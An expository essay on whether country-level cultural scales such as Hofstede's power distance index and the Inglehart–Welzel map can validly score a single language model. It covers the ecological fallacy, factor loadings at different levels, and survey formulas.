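# Applying Country-Level Cultural Dimensions to a Single Language Model

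## Country-level dimensions and the ecological fallacy

Cultural dimensions are scales for comparing countries. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, built the best-known set from questionnaires given to IBM employees. He scored each country on dimensions such as power distance (roughly, how far people accept that power is unequal). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used large surveys of the general public to place each country on a map of the world's values. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

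In recent years researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models. They put a model's answers through the calculation they use for countries, then plot the model on the map alongside the countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did this with twelve models. They used the map's ten items, which cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion are ever justifiable, and two composite indices. They told each model to answer as a human being, giving a value and no explanation. They then computed the two axes from the average answers of 88 countries and applied the same procedure to the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.66 on the self-expression axis and 0.18 on the secular-rational one. Ten models got a position,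 all on the self-expression side of the map. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT-7B, had no position because they declined to answer some questions.

The procedure doesn't require numbers from a country. It would also give a position to a single person or to ten rolls of a die. Whether that position means anything is a separate question, which depends on a problem that social scientists worked out long before language models existed.

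### What a dimension is a dimension of

Suppose a thousand people answer twenty questions. If the people who agree with question 1 also tend to agree with questions 2 and 3, one underlying dimension may account for all three. Factor analysis is a method for finding such dimensions by summarising the correlations among the questions with a few underlying variables. A question's loading is the strength of its link to a dimension. A loading near 1 or −1 means the question follows the dimension closely, and one near 0 means the two have little to do with each other. Nguyen and Ahmad used principal component analysis, a closely related method.

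The correlations are calculated across units such as people or countries, and the kind of unit is called the level of analysis. If each row of the data is a person, the resulting dimension describes how people differ. If a researcher first averages the answers within each country, so that each row is a country, the dimension describes how countries differ. A country-level dimension is therefore a scale built from questions whose country averages rise and fall together.

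The researcher names a dimension after computing it, by looking at which questions have high loadings and picking a label that seems to fit, such as "self-expression". Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its label names, for the units to which someone applies it. The units are easy to forget because the label sounds just as sensible when they change.

### Robinson's census figures

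The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration that the level of analysis matters in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). He used the 1930 United States census, which recorded who could read among some 97 million people aged ten and over. About 16 percent of Black people were illiterate, against just under 3 percent of white people. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Robinson then correlated percentages, as many sociologists of his day did when they had no data on individuals. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the share of the population that was Black and the share that was illiterate was 0.773. Across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions, it was 0.946.

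The sign of the correlation stayed the same in that case, but it reversed for foreign birth. Immigrants were more often illiterate than the native-born (about 10 percent compared with 3 percent), and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was 0.118. It was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born.

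Both sets of numbers are correct. A state's percentages show how many of its residents are immigrants and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, and the individual correlation depends on that overlap. The usual explanation for the reversal is that immigrants had mostly settled in states where the native-born could read.

Robinson concluded in 1950 that correlations between groups cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. The two could be equal in theory, but only if the correlation within areas were at least as large as the correlation in the whole population, and he thought the evidence was all against that. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, similarly concludes that group data reveal individual associations only in very rare situations. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture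 Research*, credit the psychologist Edward Thorndike with making the point earlier, in 1939. He made up figures for twelve city districts in which the correlation between intelligence and living space was 0 within every district, 0.45 across all individuals and 0.9 across the district averages. According to McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, Selvin coined the name "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

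Group-level figures can also describe something real. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalysed the same census data and found that the racial and immigrant make-up of the states could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. School segregation laws, which belong to states and not to individuals, had a strong effect, most of all on Black people. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also warn of an "individualistic fallacy", the mistake of ignoring the group. Similarly, a cultural dimension may describe real differences between countries without describing anything about the people in them.

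### Between and within

The arithmetic behind these reversals is short. Split each person's answer into two pieces: the average of that person's country, and the person's distance from that average. Do this for every question, and the covariances split as well (a covariance is a correlation before anyone rescales it to run from −1 to 1):

total covariance = between-country covariance + within-country covariance

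Each part can then have its own factor model, as *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* sets out for pupils in school classes. Each model has the form Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Θ, where Σ is the table of covariances, Λ holds the loadings, Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ is what the factors leave unexplained. Mathematically, the loadings for the between part can differ from those for the within part.

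An invented example shows how badly they can disagree. Three countries have three respondents each, and everyone answers two questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Answers to questions 1 and 2 | Country mean | Each person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | (2,2) | 2, 2, 2 |
| B | (3,5), (4,4), (5,3) | (4,4) | 4, 4, 4 |
| C | (5,7), (6,6), (7,5) | (6,6) | 6, 6, 6 |

Within each country, people who score one point higher on question 1 score one point lower on question 2, so the correlation is −1. The correlation is +1 across the three country means and +0.6 across all nine people. The total covariance of 2.00 is the sum of 2.67 between countries and −0.67 within them.

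A factor analysis of the country means would find one dimension on which both questions load positively, naturally scored by averaging the two answers. Within countries there is also one dimension, but the questions load on it in opposite directions, so the natural score is the difference between the answers. The average separates the countries perfectly but does not vary within any of them.

A lone respondent who answers (7,1) has an average of 4, the same as B's score, although nobody in A, B or C answers like that. The average is correct but gives almost no information about her, because the country scale leaves out the six-point gap between her answers that makes her unusual.

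Robinson's own equation is the same split written in correlations. When the share of variance that lies between groups is equal for both questions, it reduces to this:

pooled correlation = share × between-group correlation + (1 − share) × within-group correlation

In the example, differences between countries account for 0.8 of the variance, so the pooled correlation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The share is much smaller in real surveys of values. In Hofstede's data, nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the total variance, a figure McSweeney takes from Hofstede's own book. With a share of 0.04 and everything else unchanged, the pooled correlation falls to −0.92, although the country means still correlate perfectly. A researcher who looked only at the pooled individuals would not see the country dimension.

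Evidence is mixed on how often real questionnaires behave like the invented one. In *Individual Perceptions of Organizational Cultures*, Hofstede, Bond and Luk (1993) re-analysed a survey of 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands after removing the differences between the units. The remaining variation gave six dimensions of personal values and six of perceived practices, "entirely different" from those Hofstede had earlier found for the organisations.

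GLOBE, a large study of middle managers in many societies, gives a milder case. Brewer and Venaik reproduce the loadings for its four-question scale of uncertainty avoidance, which concerns how far a society relies on order and rules. The loadings range from 0.70 to 0.93 between societies and from 0.37 to 0.58 within them. Two of GLOBE's researchers called the within-society loadings "extremely weak". That seems too strong for a loading of 0.58, since individuals' answers to the questions are still related, only more weakly. Such gaps are common. *The Importance of Isomorphism for Conclusions about Homology* cites several analyses in which loadings were higher between groups than within them, which would be expected because averaging over many people cancels out much of the individual noise.

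Sometimes a scale works for both individuals and countries. *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* examines a questionnaire, given in 43 nations, about whether one person's gain is another's loss. A single set of loadings fitted both individuals and countries well, although the strictest version of the test, which allowed the countries no leftover variance, failed. Researchers therefore have to check whether a scale works for the particular kind of unit they are studying.

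### Three errors under one name

The literature uses "ecological fallacy" loosely, and three different errors are worth keeping apart.

The ecological fallacy proper is to infer how individuals differ from how groups differ. This is the mistake of the reader who learns from state percentages that immigrants read well. In the invented example it would be the belief that a person with a high answer to question 1 will probably give a high answer to question 2 as well, when for two people from the same country the opposite holds. (People also use the term for the cruder idea that any Japanese person must be collectivist because Japan is. Brewer and Venaik call this the averaging fallacy and argue that it is not the main trouble with Hofstede's scales.)

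In the opposite error, which Hofstede called the "reverse ecological fallacy", a researcher builds an index from questions that correlate among individuals and then uses it to compare cultures. A researcher who studied only people inside country B would build a scale from the difference between the two answers. Countries A, B and C would all score zero on that scale, even though they are very different. Hofstede objected that cultures are not "king-size individuals".

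The remaining error is to score a unit on a scale whose questions do not cohere for that unit. This error can occur without any inference from a group to its members or from members to their group. The scorer can correctly add up the answers of the respondent who answered (7,1), but the total still does not measure what it is labeled as measuring. Brewer and Venaik call this the measurement ecological fallacy. Van de Vijver and Poortinga, whom McSweeney cites, distinguish a "structure error", which is the use of a concept at a level where it does not apply, from a "level error", which is the attribution of a score from one level to another.

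McSweeney illustrates the general problem with a hung jury, which is indecisive because its members are very decisive people who disagree. A scale of decisiveness built on verdicts would be useless for scoring jurors. Brewer and Venaik give an example in which the word "participative" is applied to countries and to managers using questions that have nothing in common. Freedom House, which rates political liberty, judges whether a country's political system is participative by asking about such things as competing parties and minority rights. GLOBE's researchers judge whether a manager is participative by asking whether he or she is bossy, domineering or unwilling to delegate.

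Placing a language model on a cultural map risks scoring it on a scale that does not cohere for models. The map's formula works for nations because certain answers go together across them. If those answers do not go together across models, "self-expression" is only a label for the sum of the answers. This error differs from the ecological fallacy because the model's score comes from its own answers, not from a country's. It is not the reverse ecological fallacy either, since the map's axes come from country averages. The ecological fallacy can still follow if someone takes a dot near Sweden to mean that the model will behave as an individual Swede would.

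Even if the dot is read only as a summary of the model's answers, with countries as landmarks, a position near Sweden does not show that the model answers roughly as Swedes do on average. A model whose ten answers are all close to the Swedish averages will have a dot near Sweden, but so can a model with quite different answers. Many sets of ten answers produce the same two coordinates, just as (7,1) and (4,4) produce the same score. To support that claim, a researcher would have to compare the answers question by question, and would then not need the map.

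### How a model produces a survey answer

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and then leaves fixed. When someone enters a text, called the prompt, the program uses the weights to compute a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It then draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how it draws. At zero, the program always takes the most likely continuation, and at higher values it takes less likely ones more often.

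Suppose the prompt asks how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, and the model gives "6" a probability of 0.3, "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.1. Asking once will most likely produce a 7, and asking a thousand times will produce a spread of answers with an average near 6.8. Researchers can also use the probabilities directly, without sampling answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by rescaling the probability of an answer to the range of the original survey question and computing the model's map position from the result.

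So a single answer depends on the model's weights, the wording of the prompt and random sampling, and only the weights belong to the model. Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much wording and sampling contribute. They asked each question ten times with different random seeds and in thirty wordings, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over seeds to the standard deviation over wordings, then divided the sum by the spread of average answers across all the models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models that the researcher hopes to interpret. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent), and the highest was 5.56. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance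 between actual countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

The 42 percent figure is probably on the high side, because adding two standard deviations gives a larger total than the usual method for independent sources of noise, which takes the square root of the summed squares. The figure may also be high because nine of the twelve models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, although the larger GPT-4o still went over the limit on six of its ten questions. Other errors may have lowered the figure, because the setup could not properly capture the commercial models' random variation and recorded none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

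Even a better ratio would not show that the differences between models are cultural. Nguyen and Ahmad call the spread between models the "cultural signal", but their calculation measures only how much models differ. A model could give the same answer every time, in every wording, and its position on the map could still be as meaningless as that of the respondent who scored 4. Nguyen and Ahmad themselves say that reliability is necessary for validity but does not establish it.

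When a group of people fills in a questionnaire, the answers to different questions can correlate because each person answers every question. When a researcher puts each question to a model in a fresh conversation, the answers are drawn independently. If the prompt stays the same, the correlations between questions over repeated runs will therefore be zero, apart from chance. Any correlations larger than chance would produce must come from something the researcher varied, such as the wording, the described respondent or the model itself.

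### Individual, population or neither

How one should judge a model's score depends on what one takes the model to be, and there are three main possibilities.

One reading is that a model resembles an individual, with a fairly settled profile, and that variation between runs is measurement error. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) gives what looks like an example, placing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, with no instructions about whom to imitate, as one point among the countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If this reading is right, the natural test is whether answers to the questions correlate across many models as they do across many people. A positive result would count against using the map, because it would show that models need a scale made for individuals, and the map's axes come from country averages.

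Another possibility is that a model resembles a population. It has learned from many people's writing, and the spread of its answers may represent the spread of their opinions, which would make its average comparable to a national average. The same paper also plots many personas (described respondents that the model answers as), which form a cloud on the map. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) takes a more direct approach by asking models how a given country's answers were distributed in a given survey year. It then applies the same calculation to the mean of that distribution as to the real respondents' answers. If a model does resemble a population, a country-level scale might be the right one. But the spread of a model's answers would have to resemble real disagreement among people, and the averages of many models would have to rise and fall together on the same questions as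 countries' averages do.

Or a model may be neither. Its answers may reflect the wording of the question, a tendency to choose the middle of the scale, or what its developers trained it to say on sensitive subjects. They may cohere in a way found in no human group, or not cohere at all. In that case, researchers would have to replace human scales with dimensions built from the models' own output.

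A single dot, however precise, isn't enough to tell which of these readings is correct, because correlations require more than one unit. Testing whether the questions form a scale requires many models, or many answers from one model under varied conditions.

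## Hofstede's power distance index: how a country score is made

Hofstede defined power distance as the extent to which the less powerful members of a country's institutions and organisations expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. IBM hired him in 1965 as a manager of personnel research, and his team surveyed employees in more than 70 national subsidiaries about salary, working conditions, job security and relations with bosses and colleagues. He did not set out to measure power distance with these surveys. The team first interviewed staff, then wrote about 150 questions with fixed answers. When Hofstede left in 1973, IBM let him take the data from some 117,000 questionnaires.

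Hofstede had noticed that the patterns in the answers were clearest when he averaged them by country. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but countries ranked in the same order whether he compared their secretaries or their engineers. For *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he compared employees from the same seven occupational categories in each of 40 countries. These were matched samples, meaning groups alike in everything measurable except nationality. Because the employer and the mix of jobs were held constant, differences between the averages were more likely to be related to the country.

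Brewer and Venaik describe how Hofstede turned the answers into scores. He first calculated one figure per country for each question, either a mean or a percentage. He then ran a factor analysis to find questions whose figures varied together. Finally, he wrote a formula for each dimension that combined the country figures into a score, usually between 0 and 100.

The result was four dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede picked the questions for them after the fact, from a questionnaire that IBM had written for other purposes. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, suggest that this may have made the scales look more consistent than they were, since searching a long questionnaire for questions that correlate will turn up some that do so by chance. Hofstede did have one early check from outside IBM, when he gave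 the questionnaire to international students at a business school in Lausanne between 1971 and 1973 and found the same dimensions.

### The original formula

Hofstede built the power distance index from three survey questions. One asked how often employees were afraid to express disagreement with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). The other two gave short descriptions of four kinds of manager and asked employees which was closest to their own boss and which they would prefer to work for. The autocratic manager decides quickly and expects obedience, the persuasive one decides quickly but explains why, the consultative one listens to subordinates before deciding, and the participative one looks for a consensus.

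Golea and Balogh (2015), in *An Analysis of Organisational Culture Dimensions within the Hospitality Industry*, give the formula as follows:

PDI = 135 − a + b − 25c

Here a is the percentage of employees who prefer a consultative manager, b is the percentage who describe their own boss as autocratic or persuasive, and c is the mean answer to the question about fear. Golea and Balogh describe b as a preference too, but they calculate it from the actual boss, which matches the questions that Brewer and Venaik list. If 40 percent of a country's employees prefer a consultative manager, 50 percent describe their own boss as autocratic or persuasive, and the mean answer on fear is 3.2, the country scores 135 − 40 + 50 − (25 × 3.2) = 65.

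The constant 135 only shifts the scores into a convenient range. AFS-USA's *Hofstede's Dimension Values Around the World* lists scores of 11 for Austria, 18 for Denmark, 68 for France and 104 for Malaysia.

For one respondent, a percentage can only be 0 or 100. An employee who prefers a consultative boss, has one and is very seldom afraid to disagree scores 135 − 100 + 0 − 125 = −90. An employee with the opposite answers scores 135 − 0 + 100 − 25 = 210. If an employee changes her mind about whether her boss is consultative or persuasive, her score changes by 100 points, more than the 93-point difference between Austria and Malaysia.

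When Golea and Balogh applied the formula to 23 hotel employees, they entered the percentages as fractions (91.3 percent became 0.913), so the two questions about managers hardly affected the result. They got 82.57 and concluded that power distance at the hotel was high. With the percentages entered correctly, the hotel scores about 164, some 60 points above Malaysia. The mistake was easy to miss because 82.57 looks like an ordinary country score.

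### Correlations across countries and across persons

The formula makes sense for countries because the three answers correlate at the country level. Brewer and Venaik reproduce Hofstede's correlations across both countries and individuals. The individual-level correlations are medians from five occupational groups.

| Pair of answers | Across persons | Across 53 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Not afraid to disagree, and boss autocratic or persuasive | −0.05 | −0.44 |
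| Not afraid to disagree, and prefers a consultative boss | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Boss autocratic or persuasive, and prefers a consultative boss | 0.07 | −0.53 |

In countries where more employees are afraid to disagree with their bosses, more employees have autocratic or persuasive bosses and fewer want a consultative one. Among individual employees, these three things are almost unrelated, so a researcher can barely predict which kind of boss someone would like from whether she is afraid to disagree with hers.

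Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of how well the questions of a scale hang together. If there are k questions and their average correlation is r, once the researcher has turned them all to point the same way, then

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. The average correlation across countries in the table is 0.50, which gives an alpha of 0.75. (Gerlach and Eriksson report 0.84 for the 1980 study.) Across individuals, the average correlation is about 0.003, and alpha is 0.01.

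Some of this gap is individual noise, which averaging cancels out. But noise would not turn a negative correlation into a positive one, as in the last row of the table, although 0.07 is too small to support a firm conclusion. Uncertainty avoidance has the same problem. Its three correlations are 0.58, 0.46 and 0.44 across countries and 0.14, 0.00 and −0.11 across individuals.

Hofstede's explanation was that a culture can produce different, even conflicting, reactions in different people. For example, some employees of autocratic bosses may come to prefer them, while others long for a boss who consults them. These two reactions would cancel out in a correlation across employees, even if one were more common in some countries than in others.

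Hofstede himself, writing with the cross-cultural researcher Michael Minkov in 2011, called his dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals or as predictors of individual differences". Brewer and Venaik, who quote this passage, likewise say in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (2012) that the dimensions do not exist at the individual level and that practitioners should not use them to make decisions about individuals.

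Researchers still commit the ecological fallacy. In their later paper, Brewer and Venaik found it in all five articles they examined from leading business journals. In one of these, Chow, Kato and Merchant (1996) compared how firms in Japan and the United States control their managers. They inferred from Japan's higher power distance score that Japanese managers are far more open to directives from their superiors. That may be true, but the index can't show it because it contains no information about which individuals accept directives.

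### The 2013 formula and a single respondent

Researchers who want new scores use the Values Survey Module (VSM), a questionnaire that Hofstede first issued in 1980 and revised in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. The 1994 revision gave every dimension four questions. The wording below is slightly shortened from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

| Question | Answers from 1 to 5 | Effect of a higher number on the score |
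|---|---|---|
| 02. In an ideal job, how important is a boss you can respect? | Utmost importance to very little or none | Lowers it |
| 07. How important is it that your boss consults you in decisions about your work? | Utmost importance to very little or none | Raises it |
| 20. How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss (or students their teacher)? | Never to always | Raises it |
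| 23. Firms should avoid at all cost a structure in which some subordinates have two bosses. | Strongly agree to strongly disagree | Lowers it |

With the weights that Gerlach and Eriksson list, the formula is

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the sample's mean answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. Percentages no longer come into it, so it is at least possible to put one person's answers in place of the means.

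Suppose a respondent answers 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both brackets are zero and her score is C. If she changes her answer to question 7, on being consulted, from "very important" (2) to "of moderate importance" (3), her score rises by 35 points, which is the difference between Finland (33) and France (68) on the published index. In a sample of a hundred people, the same change by one respondent would raise the score by 0.35.

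One person's score can range from 240 points below C to 240 points above it, since 35 × 4 + 25 × 4 = 240. This 480-point range is about five times the gap between Austria's and Malaysia's scores. Country scores are much closer together because they are averages, and no national sample consists entirely of people who choose the extreme answer to every question.

A bigger problem for a lone respondent is that C has no correct value. Researchers usually choose it so that their scores fall between 0 and 100. When they compare two samples, they use the same C for both, so it cancels out in the subtraction. With only one sample, C stays in the score. If our respondent's answers add up to 35 before the constant, a C of 0 puts her level with Costa Rica (35) and a C of 60 puts her level with Panama (95), and both choices are allowed. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's website,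 reminds readers that the numbers do not really "mean" anything.

A researcher could determine C by surveying a matched sample in a country that already has a score and choosing the value that reproduces that score. But this requires a second sample that resembles the first in everything except nationality.

A language model that always gives the same four answers is in the same position as this respondent. Asking it a thousand times at a higher temperature would produce fractional averages, which would remove the 35-point jumps, but it would not supply a value for C.

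### Hofstede's rules and the Sharjah students

For these reasons, the conditions of use for Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* say that researchers may use the questionnaire to compare matched samples from two or more countries or regions. They may not use it to compare individuals, organisations or occupations, or to study one country without a comparison. People who ask whether they can work out their own scores are told, "You can, but they do not reveal your culture."

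*Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013) describes what happens when researchers skip the matching. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had translated the 1994 version of the questionnaire into Arabic and given it to 329 students at the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates. The students came from Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the Emirates. Fischer wrote to Hofstede about the study in 2006, and Hofstede replied that he hoped they had matched groups in other countries to compare the students with.

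"In for a surprise" (2012) compared the students' scores with IBM's score for the Arabic-speaking region. The IBM score was based on the answers of 141 employees from around 1970, some of them in Iraq, Kuwait and Libya, which were not among the students' countries. The two sets of scores disagreed, which was the surprise in the title. Hofstede replied that the paper compared apples with oranges, and that only agreement would have been surprising. He wrote that studies of new populations cannot be expected to reproduce his country scores, though they usually do reproduce the differences between countries.

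He thought the data were still useful for comparing the seven groups, which were more or less matched because all the respondents were students at one university. Syrian students scored highest on power distance and Egyptian students lowest. Hofstede connected this with the Arab Spring, which began after the students filled in the questionnaire. He argued that societies with large power distance tend to be unable to settle power struggles peacefully.

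The first half of his argument is much stronger than the second. Students in 2006 and IBM staff in 1970 differ in age, occupation and generation, and any of these could explain the gap. The second half relies on seven groups, the smallest of which had 24 members, whereas the current manual recommends 50, according to Gerlach and Eriksson. People who leave Syria to study in Sharjah may not be much like those who stay. Hofstede also knew how events had turned out when he interpreted the scores.

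Hofstede refused to compare the students' scores with those of the IBM employees, even though many in the two groups came from the same countries and all of them answered versions of the same questionnaire in Arabic. The mismatch is greater for a language model, which has no age, occupation or schooling, so it is hard to say what sample of people would match it. Some researchers have nevertheless given models this questionnaire.

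### Whether the scale works for countries

The index based on the three IBM questions is sound for countries but looks useless for individuals. The questionnaire that replaced those questions may not produce a sound index even for countries.

Spector, Cooper and Sparks (2001) gave the 1994 version to samples in 23 countries and found that the scales were generally inconsistent. Brewer and Venaik cite the result for individuals and say it is expected given the ecological fallacy. Gerlach and Eriksson cite the same study when discussing consistency across countries and add that some of the alphas were negative. If the questions also fail to correlate across countries, the ecological fallacy cannot explain the failure, because the scale is supposed to work at the country level.

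Hofstede replied in 2002 that the scales had to be reliable because the validity of the country scores was well established. He also suggested that poorly matched samples might be to blame, but Spector and Cooper then controlled for the make-up of their samples and found no improvement. His first argument is also unconvincing, because the established scores came mostly from IBM's questions, and their validity doesn't carry over to new questions with the same label.

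Gerlach and Eriksson tested the 2013 version on a larger scale. They used a survey from 2019 and 2020 with 22,863 participants in 57 countries, about four-fifths students. The survey included the questions for power distance, individualism and indulgence. Indulgence, a later addition to the model, concerns how freely people may enjoy life. To get closer to matched samples, they repeated the consistency analysis with only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. The alphas below are all calculated across countries.

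| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, young female students | Correlation with Hofstede's published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

A negative alpha means that scores on the questions tend to be negatively correlated. With four questions, the formula above gives an average correlation of about −0.12 for an alpha of −0.71. A country that scores high on one question will, if anything, score slightly low on the others, so adding the scores mostly cancels whatever each question measures. Matching the samples more closely raised the average correlation only to about −0.07.

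To test whether changes in national cultures since 1970 could explain the weak correlation, Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their results with scores that Taras and colleagues had compiled from studies carried out between 2000 and 2010. The correlation for power distance was 0.14, no better than with the old scores. Using students may be part of the explanation, since the questionnaire is about bosses and many students have hardly worked. But the samples could evidently pick up national differences when the questions were good enough. In the same survey, country averages for a different set of values, concerning autonomy, correlated at 0.65 with those of the World Values Survey, which uses representative samples.

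Question 23, about having two bosses, correlated more strongly with the two sets of earlier scores than the whole scale did, at 0.54 and 0.43. Gerlach and Eriksson say it is the only one of the four questions similar to an original IBM item. Question 20 seems to be another, since it closely resembles the old question about fear of disagreeing. But its correlations were only 0.14 and 0.17, so similar wording is evidently not enough to recover the old dimension.

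None of this overturns the published country scores. Taras and colleagues found that replications with various instruments matched Hofstede's original scores fairly closely, although the match has weakened over time and journals may have been less willing to publish failed replications. But anyone who gives the 2013 questionnaire to a new respondent, human or not, and places the result among the published country scores is comparing results from two instruments whose country scores hardly match.

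There are also doubts about the dimensions themselves. *A Re-Inquiry of Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions* (Orr, 2008) reports serious problems with the factor structure in American, Asian and Australian samples. Three samples are too few for a factor analysis of country averages, so this is probably another failure to find the dimensions across individuals, which is little evidence about whether they hold across countries.

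Minkov's work is more damaging, because he analysed countries and had worked closely with Hofstede, including on the 2013 questionnaire. He and Anneli Kaasa followed Hofstede's own approach but could not replicate masculinity and uncertainty avoidance across 47 countries. In an earlier study, he had tested the structure of the whole model using a probability-sampled survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. He found that individualism versus collectivism held up well, but concluded that power distance was better understood as one facet of it than as a separate dimension. If he is right, much of what a high power distance score describes about a country is collectivism.

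## The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map: how its two axes were found

Hofstede's original scores came from the staff of a single company, whereas Inglehart used data from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of whole populations. The survey's first four rounds, between 1981 and 2001, covered 81 societies containing more than 85 percent of the world's people.

Inglehart published the two axes in 1997. He averaged the answers to 22 questions from the 1989–91 round within each of 43 societies, then ran a factor analysis on the averages. On one axis, traditional societies are religious, deferential to authority and proud of their nation, and secular-rational societies are the opposite. On the other axis, people in societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first and have little trust in each other or tolerance for outsiders. People at the self-expression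 end care more about having a say and about quality of life.

Inglehart and Welzel's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) explains the axes by economic development. In their account, industrialisation pushes societies towards secular-rational values, and the postindustrial economy that follows pushes them towards self-expression. This theory requires two dimensions, but by 2005 they already knew that the data contained two. Replication is better evidence for the two dimensions. Their article *Exploring the Unknown* reports that the same two appeared in the 1995–98 surveys, even though the analysis included 23 new countries.

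### The ten questions

A country that had skipped any of the 22 questions dropped out of the analysis, so Inglehart and Welzel cut the list to ten that every round had included in the same format, five for each axis. The five-question axes correlate at 0.95 and 0.96 with the eleven-question versions. The loadings below are for the traditional and survival ends.

| Question | Axis | Traditional or survival answer | Loading across countries | Loading across individuals |
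|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God in one's life | Traditional | Very important | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | Traditional | Obedience and religious faith | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Traditional | Never | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| National pride | Traditional | Strong | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority | Traditional | A good thing | 0.73 | 0.51 |
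| Aims for the country (postmaterialist index) | Survival | Order and stable prices | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Happiness | Survival | Not very happy | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | Survival | Never | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Signing a petition | Survival | Has not and would not | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Trust in other people | Survival | You have to be very careful | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Two of the ten are small indices. The forecasting project International Futures gives their scoring rules in *World Value Survey Data*. For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. Each quality counts as 1 if chosen and 2 if not, and the index is (religious faith + obedience) − (independence + determination). Someone who chooses faith and obedience but not independence or determination gets (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, the most traditional score. For the postmaterialist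 index, respondents pick the two most important of four national aims. Maintaining order and fighting rising prices are materialist aims, while protecting free speech and giving people more say in government are postmaterialist ones. The index is 1 for two materialist choices, 2 for one of each and 3 for two postmaterialist choices.

The country loadings are high partly because Inglehart and Welzel chose questions that had already done well in the 1997 analysis. But they chose a varied set. Five questions about religion would have formed a tighter cluster, as they point out, but given a narrower axis.

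The axes also correlate with many things the ten questions don't cover. Across countries, belief in heaven correlates at 0.88 with the traditional end. International Futures lists a correlation of 0.89 between the survival end and dissatisfaction with the household's finances, which would be hard to guess from the label "self-expression" alone.

### What weakens when persons replace countries

The square of a loading is the share of a question's variation that the axis accounts for. The traditional axis accounts for 83 percent of the variation between countries in how important God is, but only 49 percent of the variation between individuals. For respect for authority, the figures are 53 and 26 percent. The share for trust is nearly the same at both levels, mainly because its loading is already low at the country level.

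Each of the ten questions belongs to the same axis across countries and across individuals, but the axes explain less of the variation across individuals. Across countries, the traditional axis explains 46 percent of the variation in the ten questions and the survival axis 25 percent, for a total of 71 percent. Across individuals, the shares are 26 and 13 percent, for a total of 39 percent. Even 39 percent slightly overstates how much the axes explain, because two principal components would account for 20 percent of the variation even if the ten questions were uncorrelated, with each component accounting for at least as much as one question.

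The loadings allow a rough estimate of how strongly the five questions on each axis correlate with each other. Across countries, the average correlation is about 0.6 for the traditional axis and 0.4 for the survival axis. Across individuals, it is about 0.2 and 0.1. These correlations correspond to a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.9 and 0.8 for countries, and 0.6 and 0.4 for individuals. The individual alphas are below the usual standard but far above the near-zero figure for Hofstede's original power distance questions.

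Inglehart and Welzel attribute the drop to random errors in people's answers, which cancel out in a national average. Such errors are surely part of the explanation, but people in the same country may also react in conflicting ways, as Hofstede argued about his own questions.

The two columns of loadings come from slightly different data. The country column uses more than 200 surveys from 78 societies, so a country counts once for every round it took part in. The individual column uses 165,594 people from 65 societies and three rounds, the same coverage as in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000). This mismatch is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the loadings.

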